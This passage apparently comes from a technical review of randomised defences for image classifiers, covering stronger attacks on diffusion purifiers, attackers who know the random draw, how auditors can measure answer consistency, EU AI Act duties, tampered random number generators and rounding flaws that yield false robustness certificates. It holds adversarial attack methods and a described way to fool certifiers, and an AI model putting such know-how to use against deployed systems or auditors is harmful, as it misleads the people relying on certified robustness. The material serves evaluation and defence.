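The results provide little evidence about repeat consistency, however, because Gao and colleagues scored every version by a majority vote over 500 draws, which made the answers very stable both before and after training. Training changed how well the network recognised noisy images. As in the one-dimensional example, they also counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. A network that can barely recognise noisy images may also be hard to steer towards a chosen label, but for reasons that have no practical use.

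The results also appear to conflict with randomised smoothing, where training on noisy images greatly increases certified accuracy, but much of this is explained by the difference in perturbation sizes. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12, whereas smoothing with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.9, even with 100,000 noisy copies. Training on noise can therefore improve the guarantee close to an image while making the network easier to attack with much larger changes.

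### Diffusion purification under better attacks

DiffPure uses far more randomness than most of these defences. The DiffPure paper reports a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. A proper attack requires computing gradients through dozens of denoising steps. Storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most researchers have, so the paper's evaluation used an approximation.

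Later evaluations used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image at each denoising step and recomputes everything else when working backwards. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that this roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant, however many steps there are.

With full gradients and EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy drops to about 46%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites 46.84% from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83%, and Du and colleagues got 45.69%. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports 48.05% after correcting errors in earlier implementations of checkpointing. It presents this as an improvement on 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, but that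 figure is for a version with a specially trained diffusion model. Ordinary DiffPure scored 55.96% in the same experiments, and 48.93% when the attack used more steps and more draws.

The choice of gradient can affect an evaluation's result more than anything else. A common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. With this shortcut, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 80% for DiffPure, nearly twice the figure from exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut fails because diffusion purifiers make substantial structured changes even to clean images, whereas simple filters such as blurring leave them nearly unchanged.

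New defences still report higher accuracy, but the attacks used to test them may be too weak. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. It scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under a suite of attacks with 20 EOT draws, but perturbations made for an entirely different network reduced its accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so 76.63% cannot be the worst-case accuracy, as Habibi and colleagues acknowledge. They also compare their network with DiffPure at 71.29%, which is well above DiffPure's accuracy when it is attacked with exact gradients.

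### Telling the attacker the random draw

Even 46% might depend on the attacker not knowing which noise the purifier will use. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. Their purifier used DDPM, a standard type of diffusion model, and had a smaller network than DiffPure's. This purifier adds random noise once before denoising and a little more after each denoising step.

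| What the attacker knows besides the model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

Robust accuracy falls by about 30 points, from 47.27% to 16.80%, when the attacker knows the noise. Some accounts compare the 16.80% with DiffPure's original 70.64%, but those two figures come from different purifiers and different attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of the protection and that the purifier is poor at removing adversarial perturbations.

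Liu and Wei ran a similar test and used it to split robust accuracy into two parts. They define "genuine robustness" as the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the draw. The rest, the "randomness residual", reflects how much harder the attack becomes when the draws differ.

| Dataset | Unknown draw, no EOT | Unknown draw, EOT | Known draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
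| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, 23.7 of the 59.3 points are thus genuine in their sense and 35.6 are residual. (The ImageNet figures are less reliable, because the attacks there used the shortcut that ignores the purifier's gradient.)

To see why the draw matters so much, Liu and Wei measured how much the purified images varied when they fixed the noise and changed the input slightly, by about as much as an attacker could. They then compared this with the variation when they fixed the input and changed the noise. Changing the noise produced about 170 times as much variance, which corresponds to a spread about 13 times as wide. With the noise fixed, purification shrank a cloud of slightly perturbed images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, while varying the noise spread the outputs over a radius of 3.28.

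In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests, purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. This contradicts the usual account, in which purification restores the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often suppress or redirect it.

Each draw sends the image somewhere else, so each has its own weak points. Liu and Wei measured how similar the perturbations were in direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Attacks made for two different draws had a similarity of only 0.08. An EOT attack had a similarity of 0.17 to the best attack they found for a particular draw. In their geometric model, a perturbation fools the classifier only if it goes far enough in one direction, and an attack with a similarity of 0.17 goes only 17% of its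 length in that direction. In their experiments, the residual shrank as the similarity rose, but none of their attacks on unknown draws had a similarity above about 0.2, so most of the predicted curve remains untested.

The genuine part of the protection comes from the purifier shrinking small differences between inputs. With more noise, it shrinks them further, and accuracy improves against an attacker who knows the random draw. For the DDPM purifier, this accuracy rose from 0.1% with 10 steps of noise to 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150. A variant that runs only the denoising half reached 43.0%. Some purifiers therefore protect reasonably well even when the attacker knows the draw, although more purification also makes clean images harder to classify.

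These results weaken the case for a single fixed seed. Lucas and colleagues found that DiffPure kept most of its robustness with one seed, but they used the attack from DiffPure's designers, which is much weaker than later ones. Under attacks with better gradients, a purifier that reuses one known random draw loses more than half of its measured robustness.

### An attacker who never knows the draw

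Defenders can object that the test with a known draw uses an attack that should never happen, because a properly built system draws its noise only after the input arrives. On this view, Liu and Wei's term for the residual, "gradient masking", is misleading, because the attacker may have no better gradient to follow.

A simple inequality helps to settle how much of this objection is right. Let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the system classifies an image correctly with perturbation δ and random draw ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

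E_ξ[ min_δ c(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min_δ E_ξ[ c(δ, ξ) ]

On the left, the attacker sees the draw before choosing δ, while on the right the attacker must choose first, as in a real attack. Choosing later can only help the attacker, so accuracy against a known draw is a lower bound on the accuracy that users would get. Accuracy against any actual attack, such as EOT, is an upper bound.

For Liu and Wei's purifier on CIFAR-10, the true figure for a single purification is therefore between about 24% and 59%. Even the lower limit is an estimate, because a stronger attack on the known draw might reduce it. The 35.6-point gap combines real protection from the attacker's ignorance with weakness in the EOT attack, and Liu and Wei do not separate the two.

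Part of the gap certainly comes from a weak attack. Liu and colleagues reduced their purifier's accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02% by using 200 steps instead of 20 and 20 draws per step instead of 10. They also found that accuracy keeps falling with more draws, though more and more slowly.

They offer one experiment as evidence that the rest of the protection is real. They limited the purifier to 128 sets of noise, told the attacker what these were, and found that a perturbation made by averaging over all of them raised the model's error much less than one made for a single known set. They infer that no single direction of perturbation works against every draw of noise. But they made the averaged perturbation with only one gradient step, and Dbouk and Shanbhag had already shown with mixtures of models that an averaged gradient can miss a perturbation that works, so the experiment shows only that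 this attack was weaker.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected the same flaw in EOT attacks on purifiers. Their attack concentrates on the draws that look most vulnerable instead of averaging over all of them. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients. Against a DiffPure system that votes over ten purifications, accuracy was 38.28% under DiffHammer and 39.45% under the ordinary averaged attack, a difference of three images out of 256. Against another purifier, DiffHammer did considerably worse than the ordinary attack. So averaging does not seem to be the main obstacle, which makes it more likely that much of the gap is real protection.

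Some designers respond by adding more randomness. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an extra random step during denoising made the purifier more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) builds a purifier around a more random sampling method and tests it with five EOT draws per step. Five is probably too few, because more randomness makes each estimate of the average gradient less accurate.

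### Averaging over many purifications

An operator can make a purifier consistent without fixing the random draw by purifying the same image many times and combining the results. Du and colleagues tested this by saving the attacked images and classifying them again, first with one purification each and then by averaging over 50. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy without an attack from 89% to 93%. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD with 20 EOT draws, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

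| Purifier | Attack | One purification | Average over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | ℓ∞ | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | ℓ2 | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| DDPM | ℓ∞ | 41.6% | 35.5% |
| DDPM | ℓ2 | 64.7% | 68.2% |

With two classes, a vote over many draws almost always returns the answer that a single draw is more likely to give. Averaging therefore lowers accuracy when an attack leaves the probability of the right answer just below one half on many images, and raises it when that probability is just above one half. The ℓ2 attacks in the table are much weaker than the ℓ∞ attacks, whose budget allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7, and they leave more images above one half.

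Much of the protection seems to come from using many draws, whether or not the final answer varies. An average over 50 purifications is nearly deterministic, and EOT attacks target exactly this average, so the mismatch that Liu and Wei describe almost disappears. If the protection came from unpredictable answers, averaging should have removed most of it, but the DDPM purifier still kept 35.5% under the ℓ∞ attack. Similar purifiers kept 16.8% and 23.7% with a single known draw. However, these figures come from three different sets of experiments, and an attack with more than 20 draws per step might narrow the gap.

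The advantage of a vote is clearer when the attacker can try again. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 for up to 100 steps and tested ten purifications at each step. Robust accuracy was 17.19% if one wrong answer among the ten counted as a success for the attack, and 39.45% if the attack had to change the majority. On ImageNet, with eight purifications, the figures for one classifier were 12.11% and 29.69%. The vote also slightly improved accuracy without an attack. The reported robust accuracy of another purifier, MimicDiffusion, was 92.67% on CIFAR-10, but it fell to 25.78% with a vote over 128 copies once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients properly.

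A vote does not protect against perturbations that survive the noise on nearly every draw. Most attacks change each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise easily disrupts such changes. Kassis and colleagues instead made smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. Against DiffPure with a vote over 128 purifications, these changes reduced accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, and with smaller votes on ImageNet they reduced it to zero. The attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, not how much any pixel changes, so the figures are not comparable with those for an ℓ∞ budget. Still, they show that a single perturbation can work against almost all draws when the attacker has more freedom, and the system is then unprotected whether its answers are random or consistent.

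## Whether users and auditors can measure consistency

Someone who receives a single label from a randomised defence cannot tell how often another run would contradict it. A system that labels a photograph "bagel" once might do so on every run or on 51% of them. Users and auditors with more access can learn more, but no level of access reveals everything.

| What the tester has | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
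|---|---|---|
| One label | Nothing about consistency | How often other runs would differ |
| One label with its vote counts | How close the vote was, and so how likely a new vote is to differ | Whether the next run will use new noise |
| Many runs on the same input | An upper limit on how often the answer changes | Whether another seed would give another answer |
| The model, the code and control of the seeds | The disagreement rate between seeds, separate from other causes of variation | Whether the live service runs the same code |

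### What repeated queries can prove

Let q be the probability that a run gives anything other than the system's usual answer. As with the spam filter that faces repeated messages, N independent runs all give the usual answer with probability (1 − q)^N. A long streak is unlikely when q is large, so seeing one puts an upper limit on q. The 95% limit is the value at which a streak of N would happen only 5% of the time:

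q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table also gives the corresponding limit on the two-class disagreement rate, 2q(1 − q), and the probability that N runs would reveal a minority answer that occurs 1% of the time.

| Identical answers in a row | Limit on q | Limit on disagreement rate | Chance of seeing a 1% minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
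| 10 | 26% | 38% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

A tester needs to run a randomised defence 299 times on the same input to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer it gives 1% of the time, so a hundred identical answers are not conclusive. Five identical answers don't even rule out a defence that picks between two answers with equal probability, since it would give the same answer all five times with probability 6.25%.

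The 3/N limit applies to one input at a time. If an auditor tests 1,000 inputs 100 times each, and q is 3% for all of them, about 48 inputs will still show no change. To get a limit that holds for all 1,000 inputs at once, the auditor has to replace 3/N with about 10/N.

An auditor measuring consistency has to count abstentions as an outcome. On the bagel photograph with a vote share of 55%, PREDICT with 1,000 copies answers about half the time and abstains otherwise. An auditor who discards the abstentions would see "bagel" every time and report perfect consistency.

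Vote counts are far more informative than repeated labels. Suppose a vote over 100 noisy copies goes 90 to 10. The Clopper–Pearson bound puts the winning class's true vote share above 83% with 95% confidence, and at that share another vote over 100 copies would pick the other class less than once in a trillion runs. Establishing the same limit from labels alone would take about three trillion queries. If the vote goes 55 to 45, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so either class might win the next vote. A defence that makes a single noisy pass has no votes to report, so its users can only repeat the query.

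### Averages and borderline inputs

Two systems with the same average disagreement rate can affect their users very differently. An average of 0.5% could mean that every input has a rate of 0.5%, which affects no user much, or that the predictions for 99% of inputs never change and the other 1% are decided by a coin toss. Fu and colleagues' noisy ImageNet model had an average rate of at most 5%, which is compatible with a coin toss deciding the prediction for one photograph in ten.

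An auditor therefore needs the distribution of rates across inputs, and can get it with fairly few runs by testing in two stages. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test inputs get a minority answer 30% of the time, and the answers to the rest never change. Running every input five times takes 50,000 runs and reveals about 83 of the 100. Running those 83 another 100 times each to measure their rates brings the total to 58,300 runs, compared with a million for running every input 100 times.

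The second stage has to use only new runs. The auditor picked these inputs because their answers changed in the first five runs, so including those runs would overestimate how often the answers change. For the same reason, an average over the selected inputs does not estimate the average for the whole test set unless the auditor weights the results to correct for the selection.

Five runs per input will miss most inputs whose minority answer is rare. If the system gives a minority answer 1% of the time, five runs have only about a 5% chance of showing it. If the system reports vote counts, the auditor can instead run each input once and select those where the top answer has the narrowest lead.

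An ordinary test set may also contain few borderline inputs, but an attacker can make as many as they like by pushing images towards an even vote, as Cohen and colleagues warned. An auditor with access to the model can make them too, for example by blending a bagel photograph into a piano photograph until the vote is nearly tied.

### Tests that a system passes for the wrong reason

These calculations all assume that each query triggers an independent run. If the service stores its first answer for a file and returns it whenever that file is submitted again, a hundred queries with the same file produce only one run, and the tester will see perfect consistency whatever the value of q.

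A fixed seed has the same effect. Suppose a defence makes one noisy pass and labels the bagel photograph correctly under 55% of seeds. With any one seed fixed, the measured disagreement rate is zero, even though the label depended on which seed was chosen. If the operator replaces the seed, or if two servers use different ones, the two labels for the photograph will differ with probability 49.5%.

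A tester can sometimes detect stored answers, or seeds computed from the input, by changing one pixel by one brightness level. If such small edits often change the label, the cause is probably new noise. This test fails against a single global seed, which gives every image the same noise. Only someone who can change that seed can find out what labels other seeds would produce.

Users and auditors can also make the opposite error and blame the defence for variation that comes from elsewhere. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts can depend on the hardware and on how many queries the server is processing together. An undefended classifier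 can therefore occasionally change its answer when the top two classes are almost tied. Updating the model between two queries can also cause a change that looks like noise.

An auditor who controls the seed can separate variation caused by the defence from variation caused by the hardware and software. Repeating a query on the same model with the seed fixed measures the hardware and software variation. Any further variation with fresh seeds comes from the defence. The check also helps operators who promise repeatable answers, because fixing the seed does not guarantee them if the arithmetic varies.

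### What the operator would have to disclose

To judge an answer without access to the model, a user or auditor would need to know:

- how many noisy copies the system used, and how large a lead it requires before it answers
- the votes for the top two classes
- how often the system abstains, and what happens to the input when it does
- whether the noise is fresh, fixed or computed from the input, when the operator changes the seed, and whether the service stores answers

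The items are of little use separately. A reader can use a count of 90 to 10 to predict the result of another vote only if they know that the noise was sampled at random. A streak of identical answers is evidence of consistency only if the service did a new run for each answer. The reader also has to trust that the operator drew the random numbers honestly.

Publishing exact vote counts would weaken security, because an attacker using Square Attack could see how much each change narrows the gap between the top two classes. An operator could give exact counts to auditors and tell users only whether the vote was clear or close. But an attacker can already infer from an abstention that the vote was close, so the operator cannot hide this entirely.

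### Measures from predictive multiplicity

Measures of disagreement among equally accurate models also suit randomised defences. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) describes two that others had proposed in 2020. Both compare the most accurate model with a set of rivals that are nearly as accurate. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single rival disagrees with the best model. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one rival disagrees with it. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) counts an input as ambiguous if any two models in the set disagree on it, which gives the same result when the set includes the best model.

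Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. If ten competing models each differ from the best model in their predictions on a different 2% of inputs, discrepancy is 2% and ambiguity is 20%. Two models drawn at random from all eleven give different predictions on about 3% of inputs on average.

For a defence with a fixed seed, each seed defines a separate deterministic classifier, so an auditor can treat the seeds as the set of models. The average disagreement rate is then the expected share of inputs whose answers would change if the operator replaced one random seed with another. Discrepancy, measured against the current seed instead of the best model, is the largest share of answers that would change under any one of the tested seeds.

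Ambiguity is less suitable, because it keeps rising as the auditor tries more seeds. An input that gets a minority answer on 1% of seeds has a 63% chance of counting as ambiguous after 100 seeds and is almost certain to after 1,000. With a single pass and Gaussian noise, nearly every input would eventually count as ambiguous, since the noise always has a tiny chance of changing the label. An ambiguity figure for a randomised defence therefore means little unless the auditor also gives the number of seeds.

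### Noise in training

Noise can also make decisions arbitrary when developers use it only during training. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, studied models trained with added noise to protect the people in the data. They trained many models on the same data with different noise and compared their predictions for each input. For each setting, they trained 5,000 models on tables of medical and financial records and 50 on CIFAR-10.

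One record described a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At the strictest privacy setting, 58% of the models classified the tumour as malignant and 42% as benign, so two models would contradict each other about 49% of the time. At the loosest setting, the disagreement rate was about 28%. (Kulynych and colleagues report twice these figures, because they scale their measure so that a coin toss scores 1.)

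The patient could not discover this by asking again because, as Kulynych and colleagues point out, training produces one deterministic classifier that makes every prediction. If a defence adds noise at prediction time, a second query can reveal that an answer is unstable. With a privately trained model, as with a defence that uses a fixed seed, someone has to train or run other versions to see how much an answer depended on chance.

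An average can conceal a lot of disagreement, as the CIFAR-10 results show. Kulynych and colleagues treated each ten-class network as ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per class. At the strictest privacy setting for this dataset, the disagreement rate averaged 5.5%, but it was about 40% or more in one case in twenty. The average would also be higher for whole predictions. Two networks that give a photograph different labels differ on exactly two of the ten yes-or-no questions, so 5.5% per question means that the networks gave different labels about 27% of the time.

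Rates of disagreement between models also varied by group. In a survey dataset on contraceptive choices, they were higher for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results by group before deployment.

They also derived how many models such an audit needs. With 5,000 models, the estimated disagreement rate for one input is within 4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. For 10,000 inputs at once, the margin widens only to 7.5 points, because the number of models needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The same formula holds for a randomised defence if the auditor makes independent runs instead of training new models, and 5,000 runs take far less computation than 5,000 rounds of training.

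In the setting Kulynych and colleagues study, training more models on private data and publishing how often they disagree can leak information about that data. Randomised defences mostly avoid this problem because their vote counts come from a single finished model. If that model was trained with differential privacy, no calculation on its outputs can weaken the guarantee.

### Using consistency to decide what people review

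An operator can also use consistency as a warning sign and send doubtful cases to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested this with groups of separately trained models. Each model k gives a probability f_k(x) that input x belongs to the positive class. They average the models' probabilities and compute

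score = |average of f_k(x) − ½| − average of |f_k(x) − f_k(v)|

where v is a slightly perturbed copy of the input, and the last average covers all the models and many such copies. The score is high if the group is far from undecided and its members hardly react to small changes. If it falls below a threshold, the case goes to human review.

Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and small perturbations change them by 0.03 on average. The group's average is 0.68, which is 0.18 above 0.5, so the score is 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15. With a threshold of 0.25, a person would review the case. The first model alone would have scored 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42, and the decision would have been automatic.

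Banerjee and colleagues trained pools of 100 language models for each task, using different random seeds and keeping only models whose error rate was within 3 percentage points of the best model's. Their main example used 408 sentence pairs, and the task was to decide whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. They drew 500 random groups of each size from the pool and measured the share of wrong predictions that escaped review.

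| Models in the group | Share of errors that escaped review |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 40% |
| 3 | about 25% |
| 100 | about 15% |

With a single model, about 7% of all cases were errors that nobody checked. Most of the improvement came with groups of up to ten models. Larger groups also sent somewhat more correct predictions to review. Banerjee and colleagues had set the threshold so that the share of cases sent to review would be at most 15 percentage points above the full pool's error rate.

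A group's score provably approaches that of the whole population of models as the group grows, but the theorem guarantees little for groups of ten, so the case for using them rests on the experiments. If every model's probability is within 0.1 of the average and the score may be off by at most 0.01, the tolerance in the experiments, one term of the bound alone requires about 3,000 models for 95% confidence.

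Even with all 100 models, about 15% of the errors escaped. Banerjee and colleagues warn that models can agree and still be wrong together.

The experiments varied the trained models and did not test a defence that adds noise to each prediction. An auditor could compute the same score across random seeds instead of models, but attacks would make it less reliable. A successful EOT attack produces the wrong answer on most random draws, so that answer can get a high consistency score and go unreviewed.

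### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. Providers must design these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and so "that they perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

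On a plain reading, this requires steady performance over time. A classifier that is right on 95% of inputs every month has consistent accuracy, even if the inputs it gets wrong change from run to run. Another paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within them or their environment. A regulator could apply that to contradictory answers, but the article sets no limit on how often they may occur and no method for measuring them.

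Article 15 also requires providers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It doesn't mention vote counts, abstentions or seeds. A provider could therefore report average accuracy, use a randomised defence and leave users unaware that some answers would change if the same input were run again. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics. These could include a test of whether repeated runs give the same answer.

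None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

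### How people react to conflicting answers

The closest evidence on how people react to inconsistent predictions concerns models that disagree with each other. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 adults in the United States. Each participant read about one automated decision, such as detecting a tumour, selecting people for a tax audit or upgrading an airline seat, and then learned that a second, equally good model would decide some cases differently. Participants compared ways to settle those cases, two at a time, and chose between them.

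Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included one, and a random outcome in 27.9%. Learning about the second model did not significantly change their overall rating of the system's fairness. They became slightly less confident that its decisions would be good and fair, but slightly more inclined to consider its use appropriate.

Despite the dislike of random outcomes, Ali and colleagues propose picking a model at random in ambiguous cases, so that most people affected have some chance of a favourable decision. According to Ganesh and colleagues, other researchers favour consistency when a question is factual or there is only one decision-maker. They favour diversity when the question is one of values, or when several organisations are deciding, so that the same person isn't rejected everywhere. By that standard, a service that identifies objects in photographs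 should be consistent.

Meyer and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted a generative AI system less after seeing it produce conflicting outputs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also considers how inconsistencies influence people's reliance on a language model. The survey itself had no question about a single service that changes its answer when someone repeats a query.

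One of its results still bears on the choice between fixed and fresh randomness. Participants usually preferred keeping the original model's decision to choosing at random. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two options are mathematically equivalent for someone who meets the system only once, so participants must have been imagining repeated encounters or valuing predictability and accountability. Likewise, a fixed seed and a fresh draw are equivalent for a user's first query and differ only when the user asks again.

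## Whether the random numbers and certificates can be trusted

The theorem behind a smoothing certificate assumes independent Gaussian draws at the stated noise level σ, and the failure probability α covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample. If the software adds some other kind of noise, the radius calculated from the vote count is wrong, and taking more samples does not correct it.

For example, suppose the base classifier has a flat decision boundary at distance d from the input, so that the smoothed classifier's true radius is d. If the noise really has a standard deviation of σ′, the top class gets a vote share of Φ(d/σ′), and the formula reports a radius of

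σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ′)) = d × σ/σ′

With σ = 0.5 and σ′ = 0.4, the noise is 20% too weak and the certificate is 25% too large.

Software generates Gaussian noise in several layers. The operating system usually supplies a seed. A pseudorandom generator, which is a fixed calculation, expands the seed into a long stream of bits that look random, and another routine converts the bits into Gaussian values. Each layer may have been written by a different organisation, and an operator who calls only the top-level function may never inspect the rest.

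### Tampering with the generator

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, assume that an attacker controls the random number generator but not the model, the images or the certification code. They concede that this is a strong assumption but point to a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted a generator with a hidden weakness as a standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in its encryption library.

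Researchers altered the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. One attack made the noise lopsided, and another concentrated it too close to zero. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies each. In the most extreme case, the reported radius was 81 times the radius obtained with proper noise.

That factor is a poor guide to the typical effect. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above about 0.8, so the proper radius for that image must have been below 0.01. The share of images with a seriously inflated radius is more informative.

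| Attack setting | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided noise, strongest | 28% of images | 81 |
| Lopsided noise, hardest to detect | 9% | 18 |
| Concentrated noise, hardest to detect | 7% | 6 |

An inflated certified radius does harm only if adversarial examples exist between the correct radius and the inflated one. Dahiya and colleagues cite ImageNet tests in which Cohen and colleagues found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius 17% of the time, and within twice the radius 53% of the time.

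The US standards agency NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random bits, which can detect these attacks only in samples far larger than the recommended minimum. For the three tests that best exposed the attacks, that minimum is 100 bits, and the tampered generators passed at that length. The attacks change the overall share of ones by less than one percentage point, whereas chance alone makes that share vary by about five points in 100 untampered bits and by 0.05 points in a million. With a million bits, even the generators under the hardest attacks to detect passed the simplest test in only about 300 of 1,000 runs, while a good generator should pass at least 980.

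Testing the finished noise is a more direct check. On 5,000 values, a standard test for normality detected seven of eight attack settings and missed the mildest version of the concentrated noise. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several such tests on about 100,000 values, which are easy to collect because one noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph contains 150,528. Testing continuously is harder because the full NIST suite takes hours to run.

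### Seeds and generators in common software

Even without tampering, an outside attacker may be able to guess the seed and compute the noise in advance. That would void the certificate for the same reason that a known fixed seed does.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on seeds. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time. Keras uses a fixed string by default. JAX makes the user supply the seed, which makes results easier to reproduce but leaves security to people who may know little about it. One privacy library also uses the system time. If an attacker knows the ten-second window in which a program seeded this way started, and the clock counts microseconds, there are only ten million seeds to try.

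The generators differ too. PyTorch uses one algorithm on CPUs and another on GPUs. Only two of the 13 packages offer a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can feasibly tell from true randomness, and neither uses it by default. Most packages check that the same seed reproduces the same numbers, but hardly any test whether the numbers follow the right distribution. Some get their random numbers through a chain of other libraries, which makes the source hard to verify.

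Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that replaces PyTorch's random functions while a program runs. Its static mode supplies a seed from the operating system if the program has not set up its own generator, and requires a cryptographically secure generator for differential privacy. Its dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the numbers as the program draws them.

| One pass through the training data | Time |
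|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15 s |
| With static rules | 22 s |
| With dynamic tests | 132 s |

For differentially private training, the static rules added only 16.5% to the time. In a separate benchmark of such training, dynamic testing raised the time from 55 to 571 seconds. Running the tests in the background and checking only every tenth sequence cut this to 108 seconds.

The static mode would make it much harder to guess the noise in a smoothed classifier, though Prabhu and colleagues did not measure its overhead for smoothing. The dynamic mode is less promising against subtle tampering because each test uses only 100 values, and the mildest attack by Dahiya and colleagues passed a normality test on 5,000. The tool also warns whenever a test gives a p-value below 0.01, so about one in a hundred untampered samples triggers a false alarm.

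### Rounding errors

Rounding can make a certificate false even if the generator is sound and the seed is secret. Because the sum of a pixel value and its noise is rounded, some results can arise from one starting value but not from another. The last digits of the noisy pixel values can therefore reveal which original image they came from.

Floating-point rounding undermines the central step in the smoothing proof, which relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that for a CIFAR-10 image in which at least half of the values are not close to black, there is another image that differs by at most two brightness levels per value but could have produced fewer than one in a million of the first image's noisy copies. In exact arithmetic, the two sets of copies would overlap heavily.

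Voráček and Hein used this effect to construct classifiers with false certificates. In a one-pixel example, standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26, although an input 0.82 away received the other class. Another classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could add such a component to a normal network to fool a certification agency that uses a known test set. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected that they were being tested and reduced their emissions.

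They had to build these classifiers deliberately, and ordinary networks showed no comparable problem. On 500 images, the standard method and a repaired one certified shares that differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when the auditor does not trust whoever supplied the model.

The fix is to draw each noisy pixel value directly from a list of whole brightness levels, with probabilities computed to high precision, so that the last digits contain no information about the original. In the one-pixel example, this reduces the certified radius to 0.6, which is too small to include the conflicting input.

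| Certification time per image | Standard | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

The overhead that Voráček and Hein describe as negligible is negligible only if every image shares the same noise. Sharing is acceptable for a fixed test set chosen independently of the noise. A live service that shared noise across images would have to keep it secret indefinitely.

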